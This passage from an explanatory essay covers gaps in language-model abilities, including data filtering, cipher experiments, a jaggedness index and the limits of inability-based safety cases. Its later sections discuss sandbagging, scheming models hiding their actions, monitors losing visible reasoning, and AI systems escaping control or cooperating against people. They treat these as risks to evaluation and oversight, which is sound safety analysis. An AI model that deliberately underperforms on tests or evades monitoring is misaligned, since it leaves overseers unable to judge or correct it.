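| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining made relearning take about 20 times as long in the largest model, while RMU added little to the filter's effect. The settings for suppression and token filtering differed slightly in the last row, so the growth between the last two rows is less certain. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning.

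The document filter withstood only about 100,000 tokens here, surprisingly few compared with 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The main reason is probably that the experiments measured relearning differently. Here, a model could get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which were new to models trained on educational web pages. In the Wikipedia experiment, the training text and the test text came from the same source, so a new style could not account for the gain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which take longer to learn.

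### Why accidental rarity might hold less well

Deliberate filtering and accidental rarity both leave a model with little text on a subject, but larger models have kept filling the accidental gaps. One explanation is that a filter targets a whole subject and removes nearly all of it, while accidental rarity leaves scattered text that a larger model can learn from.

Experiments with faulty filters are the closest thing to a test, because a filter that misses some documents makes a subject rare instead of absent. In the Spanish experiment, filtering worked noticeably less well when the filter missed just 1 percent of the Spanish text. Rathi and Radford found that the first few labelling errors do the most damage. Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, so the filter missed half of each subject. The filtered model was as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that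 was 85 percent of the way through training. The version with removable modules was only as good as an unfiltered model that was 60 percent of the way through.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn from very small traces of a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a little of it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model fine-tuned only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could then identify the city as Paris. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filters meant to improve the quality of training text, found that sufficiently large models can learn useful information even from very noisy data.

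The effect of model size also seems to support the explanation. Larger models recall more of the facts that are rare by accident, but when a subject is filtered out of their training data, they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size on that subject. Both trends can hold because the studies of rare facts measure accuracy itself, while the filtering studies measure the gap between the two models. Maiwald and colleagues report both measures for models that read protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in such proteins. Between 8 million and 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's score (a correlation) rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, so the filtered model improved while falling further behind.

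The evidence is weaker on whether filtering resists relearning better than accidental rarity does. Filters clearly outlast unlearning, but none of these studies compares a filtered subject with one that was missing by accident. Kalamang was about as absent from the training data as a filter could have made it, yet after about an hour of fine-tuning, a small model could translate into it almost as well as Gemini with the grammar book. In the protein study, restoring the performance lost to filtering cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. So a complete accidental gap might hold as well as a filtered one.

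The clearer advantage of a filter is that researchers have measured its effects. O'Brien and colleagues knew what they had removed, trained a second model without the filter for comparison, and tried to restore the missing knowledge. An accidental hole usually has no such comparison, and few people know how much material on the subject the training data contains.

### What filtering costs

A filter that catches nearly all hazardous text also removes a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* found 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it removed were hazardous. General tests of the model showed no damage, but they might not reveal a gap in a specialized field.

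Stricter filtering is not always worth the lost capability. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology raised the fine-tuning needed from 85 million tokens to only 92 million, and it made the model worse at those neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford found that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing much more text and training a larger model, which learns the harmless subjects from what remains. This takes more compute and still lowers performance somewhat.

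Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its data filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. A filter also has to recognize the subject in every language in the training data.

Removing a subject from the training data can make a model harder to control when that subject comes up. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering avoided this problem, and the model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one.

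Filtering works best when the unwanted ability depends on specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology but can be insulting without any special knowledge. Some subjects are also hard to separate from useful ones, since much of what a model needs to know to attack a computer system is also needed to defend it.

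A model can use its general ability to recover part of what a filter removes. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a model that has never seen a dangerous concept may still have all the ordinary knowledge needed to work it out. The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues provides a small example. They fine-tuned the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. The model then made up 63 percent of its original shortfall on viral proteins in one test and 33 percent in another, but it still did worse than an unfiltered model with the same extra training.

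Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with model size could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses or that a search tool supplies. None of the controlled comparisons above includes a model with more than 7 billion weights. Casper and colleagues cite a test of gpt-oss, OpenAI's much larger open-weight model, in which filtering was ineffective. They think the details of the filter may have been to blame, but developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell. It is still unknown whether larger models need stricter filters.

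## What the holes have in common and where they differ

Users and researchers found many of these holes by chance. *Embers of Autoregression* tries to predict them from how developers train the models, much as biologists often explain an animal's abilities by the problems it has to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food. A language model has to predict the next token of internet text, so under this theory that problem should leave traces in everything else the model does.

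### Predicting failures from the training objective

According to the theory, a model's accuracy depends on how often the task appears in ordinary text, how probable the correct output is as a piece of text, and how probable the input is. This should hold even for tasks with only one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant. The argument uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and this probability is proportional to

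P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) measures how well an output fits the input, and P(output) measures how common the output is. When a model decodes a message, only one sentence fits, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other sentence. But the model's estimate is never perfect, so a common wrong sentence can score higher than an unusual correct one.

For example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence that ended with "a bridge of their owl", and it wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose that, by the model's estimates, "owl" fits the coded text 20 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as common in that position. Combining the two estimates makes "own" 50 times as likely as "owl".

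A model has seen few examples of a rare task, so its estimate of the fit is less precise. A rare input can have the same effect, but only when the model needs to have seen that particular input before, as when it is asked for a person's birthday. The theory therefore predicts that the input's probability will usually matter less.

The main test uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". All 25 shifts require the same steps, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. Writers use 1 as the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right with these three shifts and less than 3 percent with any other. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on this and other tasks.

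| What varies | More probable version | Score | Less probable version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a shift of 3 | 76 | Decode a shift of 2 | 2 |
| Task | Join the first letters of words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Task | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort them in reverse | 32 |
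| Output | Decode an ordinary sentence (shift of 13) | 51 | Decode jumbled words | 13 |
| Input | Encode an ordinary sentence (shift of 13) | 21 | Encode jumbled words | 11 |
| Input | Give a famous person's birthday | 99 | Give an obscure person's birthday | 23 |

GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending (82 percent) and descending (80 percent) order, which suggests that sorting in reverse is not harder in itself. These two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text, whereas alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as its reverse. This is good evidence that frequency matters.

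Some results fit less well. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the web text the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later tested five models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* and found that Claude 3 could also decode some rare shifts. It had apparently learned a more general method, though it still did especially well at 13.

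The mistakes support the theory. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". When a model can't determine which output fits, it produces text that is common in general, such as a famous quotation.

### What remains in reasoning models

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable, but the difference between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. For example, o1 joined first letters correctly 100 percent of the time and second letters 99.9 percent of the time.

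This was partly because the tasks had become too easy. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 again did better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, so the rare task was still harder even though the scores were almost the same.

Later cipher tests suggest the same pattern but don't isolate the effect of probability. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got at most 36 percent of natural texts and at most 20 percent of random ones exactly right with a shift of 12. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names, which are often improbable strings. GPT-5 still failed most of the long ciphers that Hou and colleagues gave it.

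*Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models do better at mathematics and translation when the prompt uses more common wording. If so, the input matters more than the original experiments suggested. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that common wording is easier for a model to predict, but only hypothesizes that this leads to better answers.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiments on the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains. The theory also predicts only that one task will be harder for a model than another, not that the model can't do the harder one.

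### Which holes the theory explains

The theory covers rare facts and unused tokens well, since both involve inputs the model has seldom or never seen. It also helps explain why models read a rare language better than they write it. Shifting each letter by 13 places twice restores the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21 percent. It did worse when it had to produce the improbable text, as a model must when it writes Ekpeye.

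How often a number appears in text partly explains counting errors. GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, and its accuracy at counting words followed the frequency of the correct number more closely than the number's size. But these results don't explain why counting the letters in a word is harder than counting items in a list. We need to look at the tokenizer to explain that.

Probability explains little of the trouble with long numbers. Separating digits with hash signs helped GPT-3.5 about as much as using commas, although people rarely write numbers that way. Failures to join two stored facts seem to depend on which layers hold the facts. The reversal curse follows from next-token prediction, but it depends on the order in which the training text gives a fact, not on how often the fact appears. The theory wasn't designed for pictures, though the shortage of clock pictures showing times other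 than 10:10 looks like a similar problem.

Most of the holes do share a more general cause, which is that training gave the model little or no practice with something the task requires. They differ in what was missing and how developers or users can supply it:

| Hole | Likely cause | Strongest evidence for the cause | What closes it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Tokens hide the spelling | Separating the letters improved counts | Reasoning, code, embeddings with spelling | Mostly closed with reasoning, open in some fast assistants |
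| Adding long numbers | Tokenizers cut numbers from the left | Singh and Strouse moved the cut, and most errors disappeared | Single-digit tokens, reasoning, code | Closed with code, little tested without it |
| Reading unused tokens | The training text lacks them | Tang and colleagues substituted other tokens, which fixed most cases | New vocabulary, substitution, better data | Old cases gone, new ones possible |
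| Rare facts | Few documents contain them | Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents, and recall fell | Larger models, reasoning, search, extra training | Shrinking, and smaller still with search |
| Rare languages | Little text, cut into many tokens | Translation quality follows a language's share of the web | More text, examples in context, new vocabulary | Small for general questions in most languages tested, wide in a few |
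| Reverse recall | Training rarely requires the reverse answer | Coda-Forno and colleagues removed that practice, and accuracy fell to zero | Both orders in training, context, reasoning, search | Narrow for well-known facts |
| Joining two facts at once | The second fact is in layers the model has already passed | Extra training of the upper layers helped | Reasoning, reused layers | Unclear for obscure facts without reasoning |
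| Rare versions of tasks | Few examples, improbable answers | GPT-4 had trouble reversing the order of words but not numbers | Reasoning, code | Nearly closed for easy versions |
| Reading clocks | Disputed: judging the hands or too few varied clocks | Training on clocks helped Molmo read real ones | Targeted training | Best model 66.7 percent, people 90.7 |
| Learning new games | Partly, losing track between requests | Preserving earlier reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score | Better models, better memory | Nearly closed on ARC-AGI-3 |
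| Driving to the car wash | People leave the obvious unsaid, or the wording misleads | One informal test with clearer wording | Clearer wording | Unknown for the newest models |

### Perception, storage and retrieval

A hole in perception means that the input doesn't give the model the relevant information in a form it can use. Clock hands are an example, but this also happens with text. GPT-4 scored zero when asked to replace each letter of a sentence with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard. Typing out the keyboard's rows in the prompt raised its score to only 1 percent, while listing the replacement for every letter raised it to 12 percent, so part of the difficulty was in reading the layout.

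In a storage hole, the weights don't contain the information, as with a language the model has never seen. In a retrieval hole, the weights contain the information, but the question doesn't bring it out.

Calderon and colleagues separated storage from retrieval by comparing facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the obscure pages and 99.5 percent of those from the popular ones. But without reasoning, it could recall 63.3 percent of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

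Increasing model size mainly improved storage. Between the 1-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85 to 23 percent, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common. So for facts on Wikipedia, the hole is now largely in retrieval rather than storage. Facts that appear only on a few obscure web pages may well still be missing from the weights.

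The remedy depends on whether storage or retrieval failed, because reasoning helps much more with retrieval. In reasoning models, it recovered at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded and a far larger share of those they had. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from several answers. They conclude that models know the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it. A simpler explanation is that if one of the options is Oasis, the model can start from the band's name and recall where it first played, which is the order it learned. The result is therefore compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models seem to store the two directions separately.

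Models can miscount letters because of more than one kind of hole. One is a problem of perception, because tokens hide the spelling, but large models have memorized much of it. In a test for *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 words that each had their own token. When a model can spell a word but still miscounts its letters, it has failed to use the spelling it memorized.

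### The model and the system around it

Several rows of the table describe holes in the bare model that code or search can close, but only if the model uses the tool correctly. In *StringLLM* (2024), three models with 7 to 9 billion weights wrote programs to process strings of text. They solved only 14 to 22 percent of the tasks with random strings, although suitable programs would have solved the rest.

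A system can also have a hole that its best component doesn't have, as when GPT-Live-1 miscounted the letters in "seventeen" without calling the stronger model available to it. The user is part of the system too, and novices with a model's help usually scored lower on written biology tests than the best model did alone.

### General progress and targeted work

Some holes shrink as developers build larger models and train them to reason, even if nobody targets those holes. Recall of rare facts and performance on rare versions of common tasks have improved this way. Multiplication without visible reasoning may be another case, though developers could also have trained models on it directly.

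Other holes close only if somebody changes the data, the tokenizer or the training examples. More computing power doesn't create text in Ekpeye, and a token that never occurs in the training data stays untrained however long training lasts. Clock reading probably belongs in this group too.

A developer who decides to work on a hole can sometimes make quick progress. *StringLLM* fine-tuned its three models on string tasks, which raised their accuracy by an average of 39 to 57 percentage points and changed their average scores on general tests by less than 1.5 points. But a fix can be too narrow. Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that leading models answered the strawberry question correctly but still failed when the word was misspelled or replaced with an invented one.

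The same hole can close in either way. A developer can switch to single-digit tokens to improve addition, or a larger model can learn to add with the old ones. So we can't use the table to predict which holes will last unless we know what developers plan to work on.

### Putting a number on unevenness

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a way to measure how uneven a model is overall. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first compare the model's score x on each task with the average μ and standard deviation σ of people's scores:

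z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The fraction gives the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations. The rest of the formula clips it to the range from −C to C, for example from −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values across N tasks, with z̄′ for their mean:

J = √[(1/N) × Σ (z′ − z̄′)²]

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of zero. The index therefore measures unevenness relative to people, not ability. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

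| | Mathematics, z′ | Puzzles, z′ | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so its J fell to 0.91.

This only illustrates the method. Two tasks are too few to show that models are becoming more even, and Morris and colleagues leave measurements of real models to future research. A third task could reverse the apparent trend. If Gemini 3 Pro got the lowest possible score on it, −3, its J would rise to 2.19.

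The choice of tests also affects J. AIME has 15 questions, and the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score gives a z′ of 2.50. A perfect score on the puzzles gives only 1.57 because people do better on them. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have a J of about 0.47. The human comparison groups differ too, since people who take AIME are unusually good at mathematics.

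Any such index needs a principled list of tasks. Morris and colleagues discuss lists based on human cognitive abilities, practical skills or the work that people give to models. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten areas of human cognition, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a cognitive framework. Lists drawn from human abilities are manageable and have decades of research behind them, but they could miss many of the holes in the table. For example, a test designed for people would not check whether they can repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

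## Why accidental holes make poor safety limits

To serve as a safety limit, a weakness must block something dangerous, outlast the developer's ordinary training, resist deliberate attempts to remove it, hold for the whole system, including its tools and other models, and be verifiable. Some accidental holes meet one or two of these requirements, but none of those described so far meets all five.

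### Testing the holes against the requirements

Most accidental holes don't block anything dangerous. A model that misreads clocks in photos, for example, is just as useful in a cyberattack, because any computer can supply the time as text. A missing skill prevents a harm only if every route to that harm requires the skill. This is hard to establish, since an attacker needs only one route that doesn't.

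A safety limit also has to keep working when new models are released. According to Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 percent of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while people averaged 64.2 percent. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75 percent, so a safety limit that depended on this weakness would have lasted for one generation.

When people can download a model's weights, they can often close a hole with little effort. For example, about an hour of fine-tuning taught a small model some Kalamang. People who stand to gain from closing a hole will try much harder than that, as they did with CAPTCHAs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, warn that attackers may put much more effort into misusing a model than the developer's own testers do.

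Attackers can use the whole system, so a hole in the bare model offers little protection if reasoning, code or another model can fill it. For example, reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's hole in long multiplication, and a simple program closes it completely. Withholding tools may not help for long. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a highly autonomous system could obtain tools its developer never meant to give it.

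A limit is easiest to check when it follows from how developers built the model. The same paper gives the example of GPT-2, whose design and training data are enough to show that it can't process audio. Few accidental holes are this easy to confirm. A tester who asked GPT-5 for a fact only once, without letting it reason, might conclude that the model lacked the fact when it had only failed to recall it.

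### The case for uneven systems

The best argument for relying on gaps concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, suggest that a very uneven system may be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several fields. It would need people to fill its gaps, which would give them more chances to notice what it was doing. Morris and colleagues also note that catastrophic acts, such as a biological attack, rarely depend on a single skill.

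A simple calculation shows how much one gap can matter. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. An uneven system manages nine of the steps 99 percent of the time and the tenth 5 percent of the time, so its chance of completing the plan is

0.99⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percent. Its average success rate per step is 89.6 percent. An even system with this success rate on every step would complete the plan 0.896¹⁰, or 33 percent, of the time. At the same average ability, the uneven system is about a seventh as likely to succeed by itself.

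The result is very different if a person does the tenth step and always succeeds. The table shows the percent chance of completing the plan.

| | System alone | Person does the tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| Even system | 33 | 37 |
| Uneven system | 4.6 | 91 |

A malicious user who can do the one thing the uneven system can't do gets far more out of it than out of the even one. The argument by Morris and colleagues therefore applies to a system acting alone, and much less to people who misuse it. The argument also assumes that whoever fills the gap would object to the plan, but another AI model could fill it without any person noticing.

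How well a capability hole limits danger depends largely on which skill is missing. A system that can't plan and a system that can't read clocks could have the same jaggedness index, but only the first would need much help with a dangerous plan. Morris and colleagues present the link between unevenness and risk as a question for future research.

They also describe the "Golem Problem", in which gaps make a system more dangerous. A system with superhuman ability in coding or science but little common sense could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. The chatbots that recommended walking to the car wash made a harmless version of this mistake. A system that controls equipment or moves money could do real damage in the same way, and people might trust it because of its high ability elsewhere.

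### Choosing the gaps on purpose

Under a proposal known as bounded AI, developers would create gaps deliberately. They would choose a field and build a system strong enough in that field to be very useful but too weak in other ways to cause a catastrophe. They would also make sure that people can interrupt it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, already comes close to being such a system. A model for drug research could do without most knowledge of politics or persuasion.

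This works best when developers can separate the useful skills from the dangerous ones, which is difficult in computer security. Developers must also understand the field well enough to say which effects would be unacceptable, which rules out poorly understood fields where mistakes could do serious harm.

Removing a capability deliberately is also difficult with current methods. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that removing a dangerous capability from a model had "remained elusive technically" and might harm legitimate uses too much. Filtering the training data has worked better for some subjects, though nobody has shown that it works for the largest models. Bounded AI is an argument for deliberate limits. Accidental holes lend it some support because they show that a model can be excellent at one thing and poor at another, but nobody chose where those holes are.

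### Arguing that a model cannot do harm

Developers rely on missing abilities more carefully when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case can include an inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause a particular harm even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires such an argument to show that the system would be too weak to be dangerous even if anyone could download it, remove all restrictions and fine-tune it for the task.

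*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest way the model could cause unacceptable harm, which in this example is helping someone with technical training but no security expertise to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer instead uses puzzles in which the solver must break into a computer system to find a hidden string, and measures how well people of different skill levels solve them unaided.

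Finally, testers try to get the best possible performance out of the model. If it can't raise a non-expert to the level of a security apprentice, the developer concludes that the attack is not a serious concern. Harder attacks are then unlikely to be a concern either, since they require more skill.

This is a much better argument than pointing to an accidental hole, because the developer starts with a danger and looks for a skill it requires. Someone who relies on an accidental hole starts with a failure and hopes that some danger depends on it. Inability arguments can also reach the right conclusion. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with its conclusion.

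But the reviewers did not think Anthropic's evidence justified the conclusion. Opus 4.6 had scored so high on most tests of autonomy that they no longer showed what it couldn't do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey summary counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR also criticized the survey's wording and small sample. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that a model could speed up AI research considerably before it could fully automate the work.

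A review of a Google DeepMind safety case found a different kind of weakness. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could cause severe harm only if it could both hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can and understand its own situation at a basic level. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do neither reliably.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on the particular tests used, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in actual use. DeepMind had also not specified whether the case covered only the language model or its tools, long-term memory and other software as well.

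Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Both were human accidents, so we can learn little from them about how a misaligned model would behave, but they are good evidence that an inability to deceive people doesn't prevent severe harm.

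### What a failed test can show

Any argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit that capability. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving the prompts, adding tools and fine-tuning the model until further effort brings little gain. Even this may not be enough, because a government could fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that is better training material than anything the testers have.

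The number of attempts matters too. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* notes that Anthropic described some of its scores as not directly comparable with METR's. The post suggests, without proof, that Anthropic had done less to draw out the model's abilities. It also says that Anthropic had once planned to give its model ten attempts at each task. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a single attempt will usually suggest that it can't do the task. But ten independent attempts have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success, which is enough for an attacker who can recognize it.

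A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. If a model can sandbag, every statement about what it can do has an "unmeasurable error", according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

The usual proposal against sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of excellent performance, so that it can't easily continue to deliberately underperform. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* explains how this could instead lower the model's score. Suppose a model solves physics problems best by simulation, but all the examples use exact mathematics. Fine-tuning would then steer the model away from its best method.

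Accidental holes raise the same problems and have usually been tested less. The car wash question looked like evidence of missing common sense until one user reworded it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on what the model could do. Some developers have warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

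### Weaknesses that developers want to fix

Developers have commercial reasons to remove many of the weaknesses that make their models safer. Barrett and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem with DeepMind's safety case. A model that understands its own situation is a better product, so the company will try to build some of the abilities that its models lack according to the safety case.

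In another example, Anthropic argues in one of its own reports that a model would be unable to undermine the company's assessment of whether it is aligned, and lists "limited reliability on complex tasks" among the reasons. Unreliability is an accidental weakness that Anthropic's customers want fixed. The argument may well be sound for that model, but each improvement in reliability weakens it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected inability arguments in general to weaken in this way. If progress continues, models will cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and developers will have to argue that something else prevents the harm.

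Monitoring has a similar weakness. It has relied on models needing visible reasoning to solve hard problems, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that this need is shrinking. Accidental holes can also occur in safeguards instead of dangerous abilities. For example, safety training can be weaker in rare languages.

Goemans and colleagues warn that testers may also have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly, so that the company can release it. They recommend outside checks on the choice of tasks.

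### Planning for the hole to close

Narayanan, who also criticized Moravec's paradox, objects more generally to relying on what models can't do. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, he says we should assume that every model can escape its developer's control and copy itself, and adds, "Safety shouldn't rely on that being difficult." This is partly a precaution, but he also worries that a barrier that works perfectly until it fails leaves people unprepared. If weak models spread first, people can build defences and improve them as models get stronger, but they won't have those defences if the first model to spread is a very strong one.

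Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that defence will keep up with attack. Powerful AI systems might cooperate against people, and there might be little warning. If Cotra is right, letting people gain experience with weaker models won't be enough, and the case for deliberate restrictions is stronger. But accidental holes would be no more trustworthy, because they could close just as suddenly.

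Developers and governments can instead use safeguards that don't depend on a model being weak. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* discusses a safety argument in which one control checks the code an AI agent writes, and physical safeguards work however capable the agent is. For biological weapons, Narayanan would prefer to screen orders for the materials an attacker needs. Well-designed screening would still work after the next model learned to give better laboratory advice.

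### A temporary margin

An accidental hole can still be useful for a while if it blocks a specific danger. It gives developers time to build safeguards that don't depend on it, as Anthropic did before the Cambridge laboratory trial began.

Anyone who uses a hole as a safety limit should set a date after which they stop relying on it unless new tests confirm that it is still there. They should also retest whenever the model or its tools change, because one release can affect the hole more than a year without changes. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests testing at regular steps in general capability, measured, for example, by training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. If a more capable model does no better than its predecessor on a dangerous task, testers should investigate, because the model may be hiding its ability.

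The developer also has to act well before a model becomes dangerous. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google set alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stayed below them, the company could assume that no model developed before the next round of tests would reach the dangerous level. Suppose that level is 80 percent on some test, and that a new generation can gain 34 points, as Gemini did on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The alert threshold would then have to be

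80 − 34 = 46 percent

This protects the developer only if the next jump is no larger than the last one. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose by more than 60 points in less than a year. A developer who tested once a year and allowed for a jump that large would have to set the threshold below 20 percent. For some abilities, a safe threshold may therefore be so low that the developer has to prepare safeguards from the start.

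Goemans and colleagues add that a developer needs a plan for revising the safety case when new threats appear and for taking the model offline quickly if the case fails. They warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model when the safety case fails or expires. Anyone can keep a copy and close the hole years later, using methods that did not exist when the developer tested the model.
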